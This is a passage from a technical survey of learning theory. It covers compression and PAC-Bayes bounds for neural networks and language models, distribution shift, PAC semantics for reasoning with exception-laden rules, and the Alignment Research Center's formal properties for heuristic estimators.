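Another kind of bound depends on the rule that the learner found. It comes from structural risk minimization with every rule h in a class of its own, with a weight P(h) fixed before seeing any data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m))

The proof is the union bound with unequal shares.

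1. For a single rule, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²), by an inequality due to Hoeffding.
2. Allow rule h a probability of failure of δP(h). Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives the square root above.
3. The weights add up to at most 1, so the allowances add up to at most δ. The probability that any rule breaks its bound is therefore at most δ.

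The weights don't have to express anyone's beliefs, because a poor choice of weights makes the bound loose but not false. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) recommends weights based on file size. A rule whose compressed file is C bits gets a weight of roughly 2^(−C), and ln(1/P(h)) is then at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. To calculate this *compression bound*, a researcher needs only the training error and the file size. The closely related *PAC-Bayes* bounds apply to learners that choose a rule at random from a distribution Q. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with a measure of how far Q is from P.

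With 50,000 photographs and δ at 0.05, a network that compresses to 10 kilobytes has a true error at most 74 percentage points above its training error. The gap is at most 24 points for a network that compresses to one kilobyte, and 10 points for one that compresses to 177 bytes. The first network in the table takes up 6.6 megabytes uncompressed, so it would have to shrink enormously for this bound to be useful. Researchers get close to this by training networks that can vary in only a few directions and then rounding the numbers. Wilson cites a 2022 PAC-Bayes bound of 16.6 percent on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights, which holds with at least 95 percent confidence.

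The compression bound also distinguishes real labels from random ones. Recording 50,000 random choices among ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them can't normally have a smaller file. The bound then allows a gap of 107 points, which makes it vacuous. This is the correct result, because the network has learned nothing about new photographs.

### Bounds for language models

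A language model assigns probabilities to the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found the first bounds for such models that were better than random guessing. They treated whole documents as the independent examples and trained a heavily compressed version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They bounded the error rate of the model's top choice for the next token at 96.41 percent, compared with 99.99 percent for random guessing. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. An uncompressed model had less than half the loss, but its bound was vacuous.

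There are far more tokens than documents, so treating tokens as the data points allows the model to be compressed much less severely. But neighbouring tokens aren't independent. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) handles this dependence using martingales, which are sequences whose next step is zero on average given everything before it. The paper obtains non-vacuous bounds for models in practical use, with up to 70 billion weights.

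Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened this approach. Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and C the compressed size of the model divided by the number of training tokens. For a version of the model with rounded weights and a little random guessing mixed in, they proved that, with high probability,

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + cost of rounding

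where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. They give a typical case with 50,000 possible tokens, twenty training tokens per weight and three bits per weight. The four added terms are then about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, or 1.8 in total. The training loss is about 2, so the bound is 3.8, and guessing would give about 11. A loss of 2 is the loss from choosing among about seven equally likely tokens, and 3.8 corresponds to about 45.

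*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports further bounds, including one for Google's Gemma-2B. The table gives the results in bits per token.

| Source | Model | Bound | Measured loss | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues | compressed GPT-2 | 12.12 | 10.53 | 15.62 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension* | Gemma-2B | 13.60 | 6.43 | 17.97 |
| Finzi and colleagues | typical large model | 5.5 | 2.9 | 15.6 |

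The bound in the last row, from Finzi and colleagues, looks best partly because it guarantees something weaker. It keeps every passage of the training text fixed and redraws only the token that follows, so it limits the loss if those same passages had continued differently. It doesn't cover new documents, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that extending it to them still needs an argument. Low loss on the next token also doesn't guarantee that the model answers questions correctly.

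Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a lower bound on the share of tasks that a model solves. They further trained a model with 4 billion weights on problems whose answers a program can check. Because the starting model was fixed in advance, the bound's complexity term covers only the change made to it. They first trained a large change, then trained a tiny one to imitate it. The tiny change was on average 14,796 times more compressible. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the starting model's. The proof requires the starting model to be independent of the sample of problems, which is hard to confirm when the problems come from public collections.

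Fresh test examples can give a better guarantee for a finished network than a compression bound does. The network was chosen before those examples were seen, so it counts as a single rule with P(h) = 1. With 10,000 test photographs and 95 percent confidence, its true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above its test error, regardless of the network's size. The main reason to want a compression bound is therefore to explain why training works.

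### Does existing theory explain deep learning?

Wilson argues that it largely does, and that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". In his view, a learner can allow every rule and prefer some of them, which he calls a *soft inductive bias*. He thinks VC theory misled people into believing that a learner has to exclude rules.

His main example is a polynomial with 150 powers of x and a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the curve that fits them with the lowest penalty is that line. If the data are pure noise, the same model uses its high powers to fit the noise perfectly. So a simple, well-understood model behaves as Zhang's networks did. Linear models also show *double descent*, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model gets larger. Wilson's explanation is that once many rules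 fit the data perfectly, adding weights makes the simple ones easier to find. He concedes that researchers don't yet know why larger networks are more strongly biased toward compressible rules, or why networks are so good at learning useful representations of their inputs.

Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that VC theory supports a preference for simple classes, while Wilson's account relies on the simplicity of individual rules, which depends on the language used to describe them. Compression bounds apply to individual rules, but they are tight only if the rules that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen language. They might have short descriptions because the world is simple, or because people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns for a machine to find, but either claim needs its own defence. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) similarly treats the discovery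 that networks prefer simple rules as only the starting point for an explanation.

Other critics doubt that the bounds explain even the networks they describe. According to *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025), a bound that allows a large training error in return for a small file may mostly measure how good the compression method is. The paper also reports that the complexity term in one such bound hardly changed as the training set grew. Nagarajan and Kolter's noise example supports this criticism. Deleting the noise from their rule leaves a simple rule with a good bound, but they proved that no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original rule.

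Wilson seems right about the guarantee, and his critics seem right about the explanation. The compression bound holds for every D, without assuming that the world is simple, but nobody can tell from the theorem whether a network will be compressible. *Deep lifts* (2026) calls these bounds numerical certificates rather than analytical rates. Researchers calculate them for particular trained networks and don't get a formula for how error falls with more data. They therefore can't use the bounds to work out in advance how many examples will be enough, as Valiant's forager could with the 532 berries.

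### When the distribution changes

All these bounds depend on D staying the same. Zhu and colleagues say that theirs fail when D shifts, unless labelled examples from the new distribution are available.

Suppose a rule mislabels 5 percent of the berries on the hillside. In the next valley, a fifth of the berries are of kinds that never grow on the hillside, and the rest are the hillside kinds in the same proportions. If the old kinds keep their labels, the rule could mislabel 24 percent of the valley's berries, since it might be wrong about every new kind. If the labels change too, it could mislabel every berry. Researchers call a change in the mix of inputs *covariate shift* and a change in the labels for given inputs *concept shift*. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) derives a bound with a term for each and offers ways to estimate both.

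A mismatch between training and test distributions can also help a learner. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing When Learning Boolean Functions* (2025) shows that an efficient learner may fail to learn a class of functions when it trains on the test distribution, even though it could learn that class by training on a different distribution.

Learners can check some assumptions about the distribution. Many fast learning algorithms are guaranteed to work only if the inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian (the bell curve in many dimensions). *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan, 2022) introduced *testable learning*, in which a test accepts or rejects the sample. If D is Gaussian, the test must accept with high probability. And whenever D is likely to pass, even if it isn't Gaussian,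 the learner's rule must with high probability be nearly as good as the best in the class.

The second requirement makes the problem manageable because the test only has to check the features of a Gaussian that the learner's proof uses, not establish that D is Gaussian. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan compare the sample's *moments* (averages of products of the input's coordinates) with those of a Gaussian. If there are n coordinates and every moment of degree d is within 1/n^Δ of the Gaussian's, then the moment of that degree in any direction is within n^d/n^Δ of the Gaussian's. With Δ large enough, checking a limited number of averages therefore ensures that the moments are close to the Gaussian's in infinitely many directions.

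Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Vasilyan extended the idea to distribution shift in 2024, in a model called *testable learning with distribution shift* (TDS learning). The learner gets labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled ones from the new. It must either output a rule that does well on the new distribution or reject the new data altogether, and it may not reject if the distribution hasn't changed. An earlier model, PQ learning, lets the learner abstain on individual cases. According to *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), PQ learning can handle extreme shifts, but its algorithm relies on a subroutine for empirical risk minimization, which can be very slow. The first efficient TDS algorithms, for classes such as half-planes in many dimensions, require a well-behaved training distribution.

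With such a test, the forager could use unlabelled berries from the next valley to find out whether the hillside rule is safe to use there, instead of assuming that the mix of berries is the same. But unlabelled berries can't show that a kind edible on the hillside is poisonous in the valley, so the guarantee still needs an assumption connecting the labels in the two places. The test also needs examples from the new setting, so the collector of dated emeralds, who has none from after time t, can't use it.

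### What this means for a standard of success

The rules that Zhang's networks learned were approximately correct on real photographs, so the networks met the aim of Valiant's definition reasonably well, though they did not meet the condition under which VC theory can prove in advance that a learner will succeed for every distribution D. Not meeting that condition is no evidence that a learner will fail. Researchers responded by looking for other conditions, such as a short description of the learned rule or a test that the data pass, but the resulting guarantees are often available only after training.

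A proposed standard for heuristic estimators could develop in the same way, so it shouldn't be rejected just because its first theorems cover only very simple networks. But a theorem can hold for every network and still guarantee nothing better than guessing, as vacuous bounds do. A guarantee for an estimator should therefore also specify a method that uses less compute and that the estimator beats.

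## PAC semantics: the same standard applied to commonsense reasoning

The learned rules so far have only labeled the next case, but people also combine rules. Someone who has learned that soft berries are ripe, and separately that ripe berries are edible, will eat a soft berry without having tested whether soft berries are edible. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (Valiant, 2026) gives the example of asking whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine. Few people have learned the answer directly, but most can work it out by combining things they learned separately.

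Ordinary logic lets us combine rules that have no exceptions, but everyday rules usually have some. A single penguin makes "all birds fly" false, so the rule can't be used to support a conclusion. From the 1990s on, Valiant and a few others tried to use PAC learning to define what rules with exceptions mean.

### Rules that are true most of the time

Valiant called the idea *PAC semantics*. Brendan Juba's *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (2012) defines it using a distribution D over situations, where each situation is a list of yes-or-no facts. A formula is *(1 − ε)-valid* if it is true with probability at least 1 − ε in a situation drawn from D.

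If the forager's rule "edible if and only if soft and not shiny" has a true error of at most 5 percent, it is 0.95-valid. PAC learners therefore produce formulas of this kind, but a formula can also come from a textbook or a friend. In *A Neuroidal Architecture for Cognitive Computation*, Valiant (1998) treats a rule typed in by a programmer as a working hypothesis, to be dropped if evidence builds up against it. He contrasts this with earlier work by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, for whom "P implies Q" was a claim about every possible state of the world. Under PAC semantics, "P implies Q" is a claim about one environment, described by the features that one system can detect, and anyone who can draw situations from that environment can test the claim by counting how often it holds.

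### Adding up the errors

Any valid argument in ordinary logic can still be used with premises of this kind. The conclusion is true wherever all the premises are true, so it can fail only where at least one premise fails. By the union bound, the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' separate errors, however long the proof is. A conclusion drawn from two rules that are each 90 percent accurate is therefore at least 80 percent accurate.

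With rules that are each 0.99-valid, the guarantee runs out at a hundred.

| Rules used | Guaranteed validity of the conclusion | Chance that all the rules hold, if exceptions are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.37 |

Juba proves that the guarantee is the best possible without knowing more about D, provided that no rule follows from the others. Suppose there are ten rules, and D gives probability 0.90 to a situation where they all hold and 0.01 to each of ten situations where only one rule fails, a different one each time. The probability that all ten hold is then exactly 0.90. With a hundred rules, the exceptions can have a total probability of 1, so that one rule is wrong in every situation even though each is right 99 percent of the time.

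To guarantee that a conclusion drawn from a hundred rules is 0.90-valid, a reasoner needs each rule to be 0.999-valid. If the rules are conjunctions over twenty attributes, 31,183 examples are enough to learn all hundred to that accuracy with 99 percent confidence, by the finite-class bound. The forager needed 532 examples to learn one rule with an error of at most 5 percent.

A large system has this problem even before it starts to reason. Valiant imagined one with perhaps hundreds of thousands of learned recognisers, each right on 99 percent of inputs. With 100,000 of them, an average of 1,000 are wrong about any given input, and some will contradict the correct ones, so that the system classifies one animal as both a horse and a dog. His remedy was to learn which recogniser should give way. For example, the system might accept "horse" only if

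horse − zebra − donkey ≥ 1

where each term is 1 if that recogniser responds and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm called Winnow, due to Nick Littlestone, can learn such a condition from a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of recognisers, as long as few of them are relevant.

Valiant turned these ideas into a formal system in *Robust logics* (2000), with learnable rules, an efficient proof procedure, and polynomial bounds on the complexity and accuracy of both learning and deduction. The rules apply to a *scene*, a small collection of objects and the relations among them. If Bob insulted Joe and Sue likes Joe in a scene, a learned rule might add that Sue takes revenge on Bob, and another rule can then use that conclusion.

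The guarantee for such a chain requires a stronger assumption than the forager's, because the rules must also stay accurate on scenes that the reasoner has added to.

### Answering a question without writing down the rules

Learning rules and then reasoning with them can be intractable at both stages. *Learning to reason* (1997), by Roni Khardon and Dan Roth, proposed treating learning as part of the inference process. According to Juba, they showed that a system could efficiently answer certain queries about a world governed by an unknown DNF formula, an "or" of conjunctions. Nobody knew how to learn such formulas efficiently from random examples, and the queries were NP-hard to answer even given the formula. Their system avoided both difficulties by answering the queries directly from the examples.

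When the examples are complete, the reasoner can find out how often a formula is true by checking it on each example and counting. If the examples contain no information, the reasoner has to show that the formula is true in every possible situation, which is intractable in general. Most real observations fall between these extremes. Khardon and Roth had dealt with incomplete examples in *Learning to Reason with a Restricted View* (1995), but only for a limited kind of formula.

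Juba presented a more general method, also in 2013, in *Implicit Learning of Common Sense for Reasoning*. In his example, a visitor to an aviary knows that the birds there fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. At feeding time, the visitor sees that most of the birds don't eat fish, but learns nothing about which ones fly. The method goes through the birds one at a time to find out whether most of them fly.

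1. Fill in what the visitor saw, for instance that this bird does not eat fish.
2. Try to prove from these facts and the background knowledge that the bird flies. Penguins eat fish, so this bird is not a penguin, so it flies.
3. If there is no such proof, count a failure. This happens when the bird eats fish, or when the visitor couldn't see whether it did.
4. Answer "yes" if the failures make up at most a fraction ε of the sample.

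The answer depends on the fact that most birds in the aviary don't eat fish, but the method never produces an explicit rule to that effect. Juba calls this *implicit learning*.

The guarantee also involves a margin γ and a chance of error δ. If ε is 0.10, γ is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, the visitor needs to observe 922 birds and can allow 92 failures. The method has at least a 99 percent chance of answering correctly in each of two cases. It should answer "no" if more than 15 percent of the birds are counterexamples, which fit the background knowledge but don't fly. It should answer "yes" if, for at least 95 percent of birds, the visitor would see that the bird doesn't eat fish, since that fact completes the proof. Between these cases, it may answer either way.

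Hidden information can't produce an unwarranted "yes", even if what the visitor sees depends on the birds themselves. No sound proof from true observations and the background knowledge can show that a flightless bird flies, so every counterexample counts as a failure. Hidden information can, however, turn a deserved "yes" into a "no". If the background knowledge has exceptions, its error must be added to the 15 percent.

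The figure of 922 doesn't depend on how many attributes a bird has or how many rules might describe it, because the method tests only one query. For a million queries fixed in advance, 3,685 birds would be enough. Computing time depends on the proofs, so Juba restricts the search to kinds of proof that a computer can find quickly. He shows that most of the restricted proof systems already in use are suitable.

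Leaving the rules unwritten also makes exceptions easier to handle. Learning explicit conjunctions that are only approximately right is the agnostic problem. An efficient method for it would also learn all DNF formulas efficiently, and Juba described DNF learning in 2012 as the central open problem of learning theory. His method avoids that problem because it outputs only an answer. However, this leaves no rule to inspect, and each new question requires another pass through the sample. In *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning* (2019), Juba showed how to modify some proof-search algorithms so that they learn explicit rules while looking for a proof of a given query.

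### Penguins

Suppose each situation contains one animal. In 30 percent of situations it is a bird, including 2 percent where it is a penguin and 1 percent where it is another flightless bird.

| Rule | Validity over all situations | Accuracy when the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Birds fly | 0.97 | 90% |
| Penguins don't fly | 1.00 | 100% |
| Penguins fly | 0.98 | 0% |

"Birds fly" is 0.97-valid although it fails for every penguin. "Penguins fly" is 0.98-valid, because 98 percent of the animals are not penguins, and in logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Together, "penguins are birds", "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" imply that the animal is not a penguin. That conclusion is also 0.98-valid, but it doesn't help someone who is looking at a penguin.

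One could instead measure a rule by its accuracy in the situations where it applies, as Valiant did in 1998. "Penguins fly" then has an accuracy of zero, but a conclusion's error rate can exceed the sum of its premises' error rates. "Penguins are birds" is always right and "birds fly" is right 90 percent of the time, yet the conclusion that penguins fly is never right. The other definition makes deduction safe, but it allows a rule to be wrong about every member of a rare group.

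A strict enough overall guarantee does cover penguins, but the rarer the group, the stricter the guarantee must be. If a group makes up a fraction p of situations, a rule with overall error ε can be wrong about at most a fraction ε/p of that group. To guarantee that a rule about flying is right about 95 percent of penguins, the rule would have to be 0.999-valid.

Valiant also discussed a standard puzzle about a bird called Tweety. People who hear only that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, and they withdraw the conclusion when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. Ordinary logic doesn't allow the withdrawal, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Valiant's system would learn the rule "if it is recognised as a bird and not recognised as a penguin, it flies". An animal may go unrecognised as a penguin either because it isn't one or because nobody has said it is. The rule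 is justified if, in past cases where a bird came up and nobody mentioned penguins, the bird usually flew.

This is a sensible account of why people jump to the conclusion. It also shows that the conclusion depends on what speakers tend to mention as well as on facts about birds. In a penguin house, where keepers call the penguins "the birds", the same rule would nearly always be wrong.

### What default logic was for

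Raymond Reiter published *default logic* in 1980 as a way to draw conclusions about particular cases. For example, a rule might say "if Tweety is a bird, and nothing known rules out that Tweety flies, conclude that Tweety flies". Difficulties arise when defaults conflict. If birds normally fly and penguins normally don't, the logic permits either conclusion about a penguin unless one default has priority. In the *Yale shooting problem*, described by Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a person. By default things stay as they are, which suggests both that the gun is still loaded when fired and that the person is still alive afterwards, but a shot from a loaded gun would kill the person. Researchers wanted a principle that would select the sensible conclusion in cases like these.

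PAC semantics gives a default a testable meaning. Two people who disagree about whether "birds fly" is a good default for some environment can count how often it holds there. Juba makes a similar point about planning programs, which assume that nothing changes unless an action changes it. This assumption can be (1 − ε)-valid even though nobody can list every way it might fail. A plan that relies on it may therefore have been a good plan even if it fails for unforeseen reasons.

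PAC semantics doesn't determine whether Tweety flies, because a guarantee about how often a rule holds in D doesn't settle which of two clashing rules to follow. Valiant's answer was that a system should learn this too. After enough encounters with penguins, it would replace "birds fly" with "birds that are not penguins fly". This works for common clashes, but if penguins turned up once in 10,000 situations, a sample of 532 would contain none about 95 percent of the time. A learner could then meet its guarantee without discovering the clash. Valiant writes that reasoning matters most in novel situations, where people lack experience of similar ones, but a guarantee based on frequency is least useful there. A standard for heuristic estimators that averaged over many networks would have a similar gap, because an estimator could meet it while being badly wrong about a rare kind of network.

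### Uptake

Only a small group of researchers has developed the approach. *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (2019), by Vaishak Belle and Juba, extended implicit learning to general statements about infinitely many objects. *Learning Implicitly with Noisy Data in Linear Arithmetic* (2020) applied it to numerical constraints when the observations are inexact. *Learnability with PAC Semantics for Multi-agent Beliefs*, by Mocanu, Belle and Juba, applied it to what several agents believe about the world and about one another. The ACM's page for Khardon and Roth's 1995 paper lists nine citations, though such counts are often incomplete.

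PAC semantics has had few applications. In a 2008 experiment that Valiant describes as small-scale, Loizos Michael and Valiant found that chaining learned rules improved a program's guesses at missing words in text. Michael's *Machines with WebSense* (2013) describes a search engine that answers queries by reasoning with rules learned from the web.

Machines have acquired a good deal of common sense without anyone building a logic into them. Most large language models, for example, can now answer the question about Aristotle's coffee machine. Valiant knows of no guarantee for their chains of reasoning comparable to the one in robust logic, and in 2026 he proposed a way to combine language models with robust logic. Software would first annotate the training text with explicit relations. In "Bob insulted Joe", it would tag Bob as someone who insults and Joe as someone insulted. Many rules about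 relations could then be written as "or"s of short conjunctions of tags, a class that is PAC learnable when the length of the conjunctions is limited.

The tags don't record who insulted whom, so if a passage contains two insults, a rule may pair the wrong people. Valiant's formal result therefore covers only scenes in which no relation occurs twice. He expects the method to work on ordinary text too, but says experiments are needed to test this.

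## Heuristic estimators judged by the coherence of their estimates

When a conclusion depends on a hundred rules that are each right 99 percent of the time, we can't guarantee anything about the conclusion. If the rules' exceptions are independent, all hundred hold about 37 percent of the time. Someone who knows nothing about how the exceptions are related can't prove that figure, but it is still a sensible best guess.

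Mathematicians often make guesses of this kind without exact rules. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether such rules could exist, as they do for proofs. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use the answer to predict how neural networks behave.

### Treating things as unrelated

A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. It is very hard to calculate how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but easy to guess. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs, called twin primes, up to N. That number increases without limit as N grows, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes.

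The guess relies on the *presumption of independence*. A reasoner who knows nothing about how X and Y are related estimates the average of their product as the product of their averages:

E[XY] ≈ E[X]E[Y]

Further arguments can overturn the guess. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes of the form x and x + 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. For twin primes, the known corrections together only raise the estimate by about 30 percent. The largest is that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime.

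A correction can also reverse an estimate completely. The presumption of independence gives a probability of 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, but the equation has none. The possible solutions are not independent, because every large one would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate falls from 1 to 0. So even an estimate of 1 can be wrong if there is a relationship that nobody has noticed.

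The method does better with a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, where it predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none. A counterexample appeared in 1988, and the smallest has d = 422,481.

Christiano and colleagues also sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. Without a formal standard, they said, they couldn't tell how often someone could argue just as convincingly for a false conclusion.

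### An estimator and a shared input

A heuristic estimator is an efficient program G that takes a quantity Y and a set of arguments π and returns a best guess of Y, written G(Y | π). It is modeled on a proof checker, which reports whether a text proves a statement, disproves it or does neither. Like a proof checker, an estimator does not look for arguments of its own, but it always returns a number, even when it is given no arguments.

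Suppose z₁ and z₂ are drawn independently from a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. A small computation outputs (z₁ + z₂)(z₂ + 1). What is its average output?

1. The average of z₁ + z₂ is 0, and the average of 1 + z₂ is 1.
2. With no argument about how the two factors are related, the estimator multiplies their averages and returns 0.
3. Someone now supplies the argument that z₂ is part of both factors, so both tend to be high when z₂ is high. The *covariance* of two quantities is the average product of their distances from their own averages. Here it is the average of (z₁ + z₂)z₂, which is 0 + 1 = 1.
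4. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the estimator now returns 0 + 1 = 1.

Multiplying out the brackets confirms the answer. The product is z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ + z₂², and only the last term has a nonzero average. In a large computation, tracking the covariance of every pair of intermediate results may be too slow. An argument can then be a list of the pairs worth tracking, and the estimator treats all other covariances as zero.

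Sampling would also give an answer close to 1, and the definition of a heuristic estimator allows it. But sampling would not show that the shared z₂ is the reason. Christiano and colleagues wanted *deductive* estimators, which work forward from the definition of a computation instead of generalising from its outputs. They could not define this distinction formally.

### Six properties

They proposed six properties that a good estimator should have.

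| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a plain number is that number. |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. |
| Respect for proofs | Anyone with a proof that Y ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y at 0 or above, whatever other arguments there are. |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument that has nothing to do with Y leaves the estimate of Y unchanged. |
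| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging arguments makes no difference. |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates. |

The requirements about irrelevant arguments and independence are stated only informally, but the list still excludes some estimators that might look reasonable. One takes the midpoint between the highest proven lower bound and the lowest proven upper bound. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint rule then estimates each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) as one half. These estimates add up to 2, but the four quantities always add up to 1, so the rule is not linear.

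Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. *Cumulant propagation*, a method that tracks covariances and their higher-order counterparts, has all of them except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, and Y has a covariance of 0.9 with both X and Z. If no argument mentions X and Z together, the method sets their covariance to 0. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although the average of a square can't be negative.

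Replacing every negative estimate with 0 would discard information, and a simple version of this repair would also break linearity. A better guess is that X and Z are related, because both follow Y closely. Setting their covariance to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 raises the estimate to 0.42. Christiano and colleagues could make similar repairs for relationships between two quantities, but for relationships among three or more, they knew of no repair that avoided an exponential slowdown.

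*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) reports an algorithm, due to Neyman, that has a different combination of properties, linearity and respect for proofs, for circuits that compute with yes-or-no values. The algorithm lists the constraints that these properties place on its estimates and solves them together. However, uninformative arguments change its estimates.

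Requiring every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth would also be too strict. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

Someone who chooses arguments to mislead can distort an estimate much more, and letting an opponent reply doesn't always correct it. For example, suppose a sum has 300 terms, of which 100 are 2 and 200 are −1, and an estimator counts each unseen term as 0. If one debater reveals a 2 on each turn and the other a −1, the estimate after a hundred turns each is 100, though the true sum is 0. The second debater could correct this by revealing the remaining hundred terms, but Christiano and colleagues showed that with some infinite sums the debate never reaches the right answer.

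### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

The 2024 paper also proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. It based this requirement on the *law of iterated expectations* in probability theory, E[E[Y | more] | less] = E[Y | less], where "more" includes all the information in "less". For example, if a forager expects tomorrow's evidence, on average, to raise their estimate of how many berries are edible, they should raise the estimate today.

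Christiano and colleagues illustrated the idea with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any are calculated, each of the twenty digits might be anything from 0 to 9, so a sensible estimate of the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The digit for √101 turns out to be 5, which raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The next digit is 4, which brings it back to 90. Calculating all twenty digits gives the exact sum, 78.

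They formalised the principle in two ways. The *subjective* approach applies the estimator to its own output. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is part of it, *iterated estimation* requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

After the calculation for √101 alone, for example, the estimator should put its own next estimate at 90.5. *Error orthogonality* covers errors that an estimate of something else could predict. Suppose the estimate of Y tends to be too low whenever the estimate of some quantity X is high. Adding a small multiple of the estimate of X would then improve the estimate of Y. To exclude this, error orthogonality requires that

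G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π.

These equations may be too easy to satisfy. A programmer could make the estimator recognise expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and return G(Y | Π′), which would satisfy iterated estimation "by fiat". The equations also barely constrain estimates of simple quantities, because even the simplest case contains the estimator's own code.

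A more serious weakness is that an estimator may be unable to predict its own errors even when others easily can. For example, suppose an estimator assumes that every unknown digit is 9. It starts at 180, and after the calculation for √101 it returns 5 + 19 × 9 = 176. Because it assumes the next digit is also 9, it expects its next estimate to be 176, so it satisfies iterated estimation. If the only arguments are calculations of single digits, linearity and respect for proofs don't exclude it either. Yet an observer could predict that its estimate will keep falling.

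The *objective* approach can exclude it. Here the outer G gives way to an average over a distribution D of quantities like Y. For a chosen predictor X, the estimator is *X-accurate* if

E_D[(Y − G(Y | Π)) · X] = 0

When X is 1, the errors must average zero. The estimator that favours nines would fail this test over a random selection of such sums. But an estimator can pass it and still be poor. Suppose Y is 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with average 0. An estimator that always returns 0 has errors that average zero, and so does one that returns 3c₂. Both fail the test with X = c₁, because adding 2c₁ would improve either estimate.

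An estimator that is accurate for every predictor in a set S is optimal in the sense that adding a weighted combination of those predictors to its estimate would never reduce its average squared error over D. This guarantee is close to that of agnostic learning and is relativized in the same sense. Its strength depends on the choice of S and D.

### Two barriers

The researchers then tried to build accurate estimators for two problems. The first concerns n random numbers that jointly follow a bell curve and each average zero. Given the covariance of every pair, what is the average of their product? For four numbers it is

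c₁₂c₃₄ + c₁₃c₂₄ + c₁₄c₂₃

where c₁₂ is the covariance of the first and second, and so on. There is one term for each way of dividing the numbers into pairs. With twenty numbers there are 654,729,075 terms, so an estimator has to make do with part of the sum. Some large parts are easy to compute. Splitting the twenty numbers into five groups of four, and pairing only within groups, gives 243 terms as a product of five short sums.

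The difficulty is merging two such partial sums. The estimator should add them if they share no terms, but count them only once if they are identical. If each has 100 terms, 50 of them shared, and D draws the covariances independently from a bell curve, the best weighted combination gives each sum a weight of two thirds. The estimator therefore needs the number of shared terms, and Christiano and colleagues proved that finding this number can be as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, which computer scientists believe is infeasible for large puzzles.

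The theorem covers only weighted combinations. The researchers conjectured that no other efficient method would achieve exact accuracy either. For approximate accuracy, they could estimate the overlap by sampling, but their method can become exponentially slow when two sums are nearly identical. They left open whether a better method exists.

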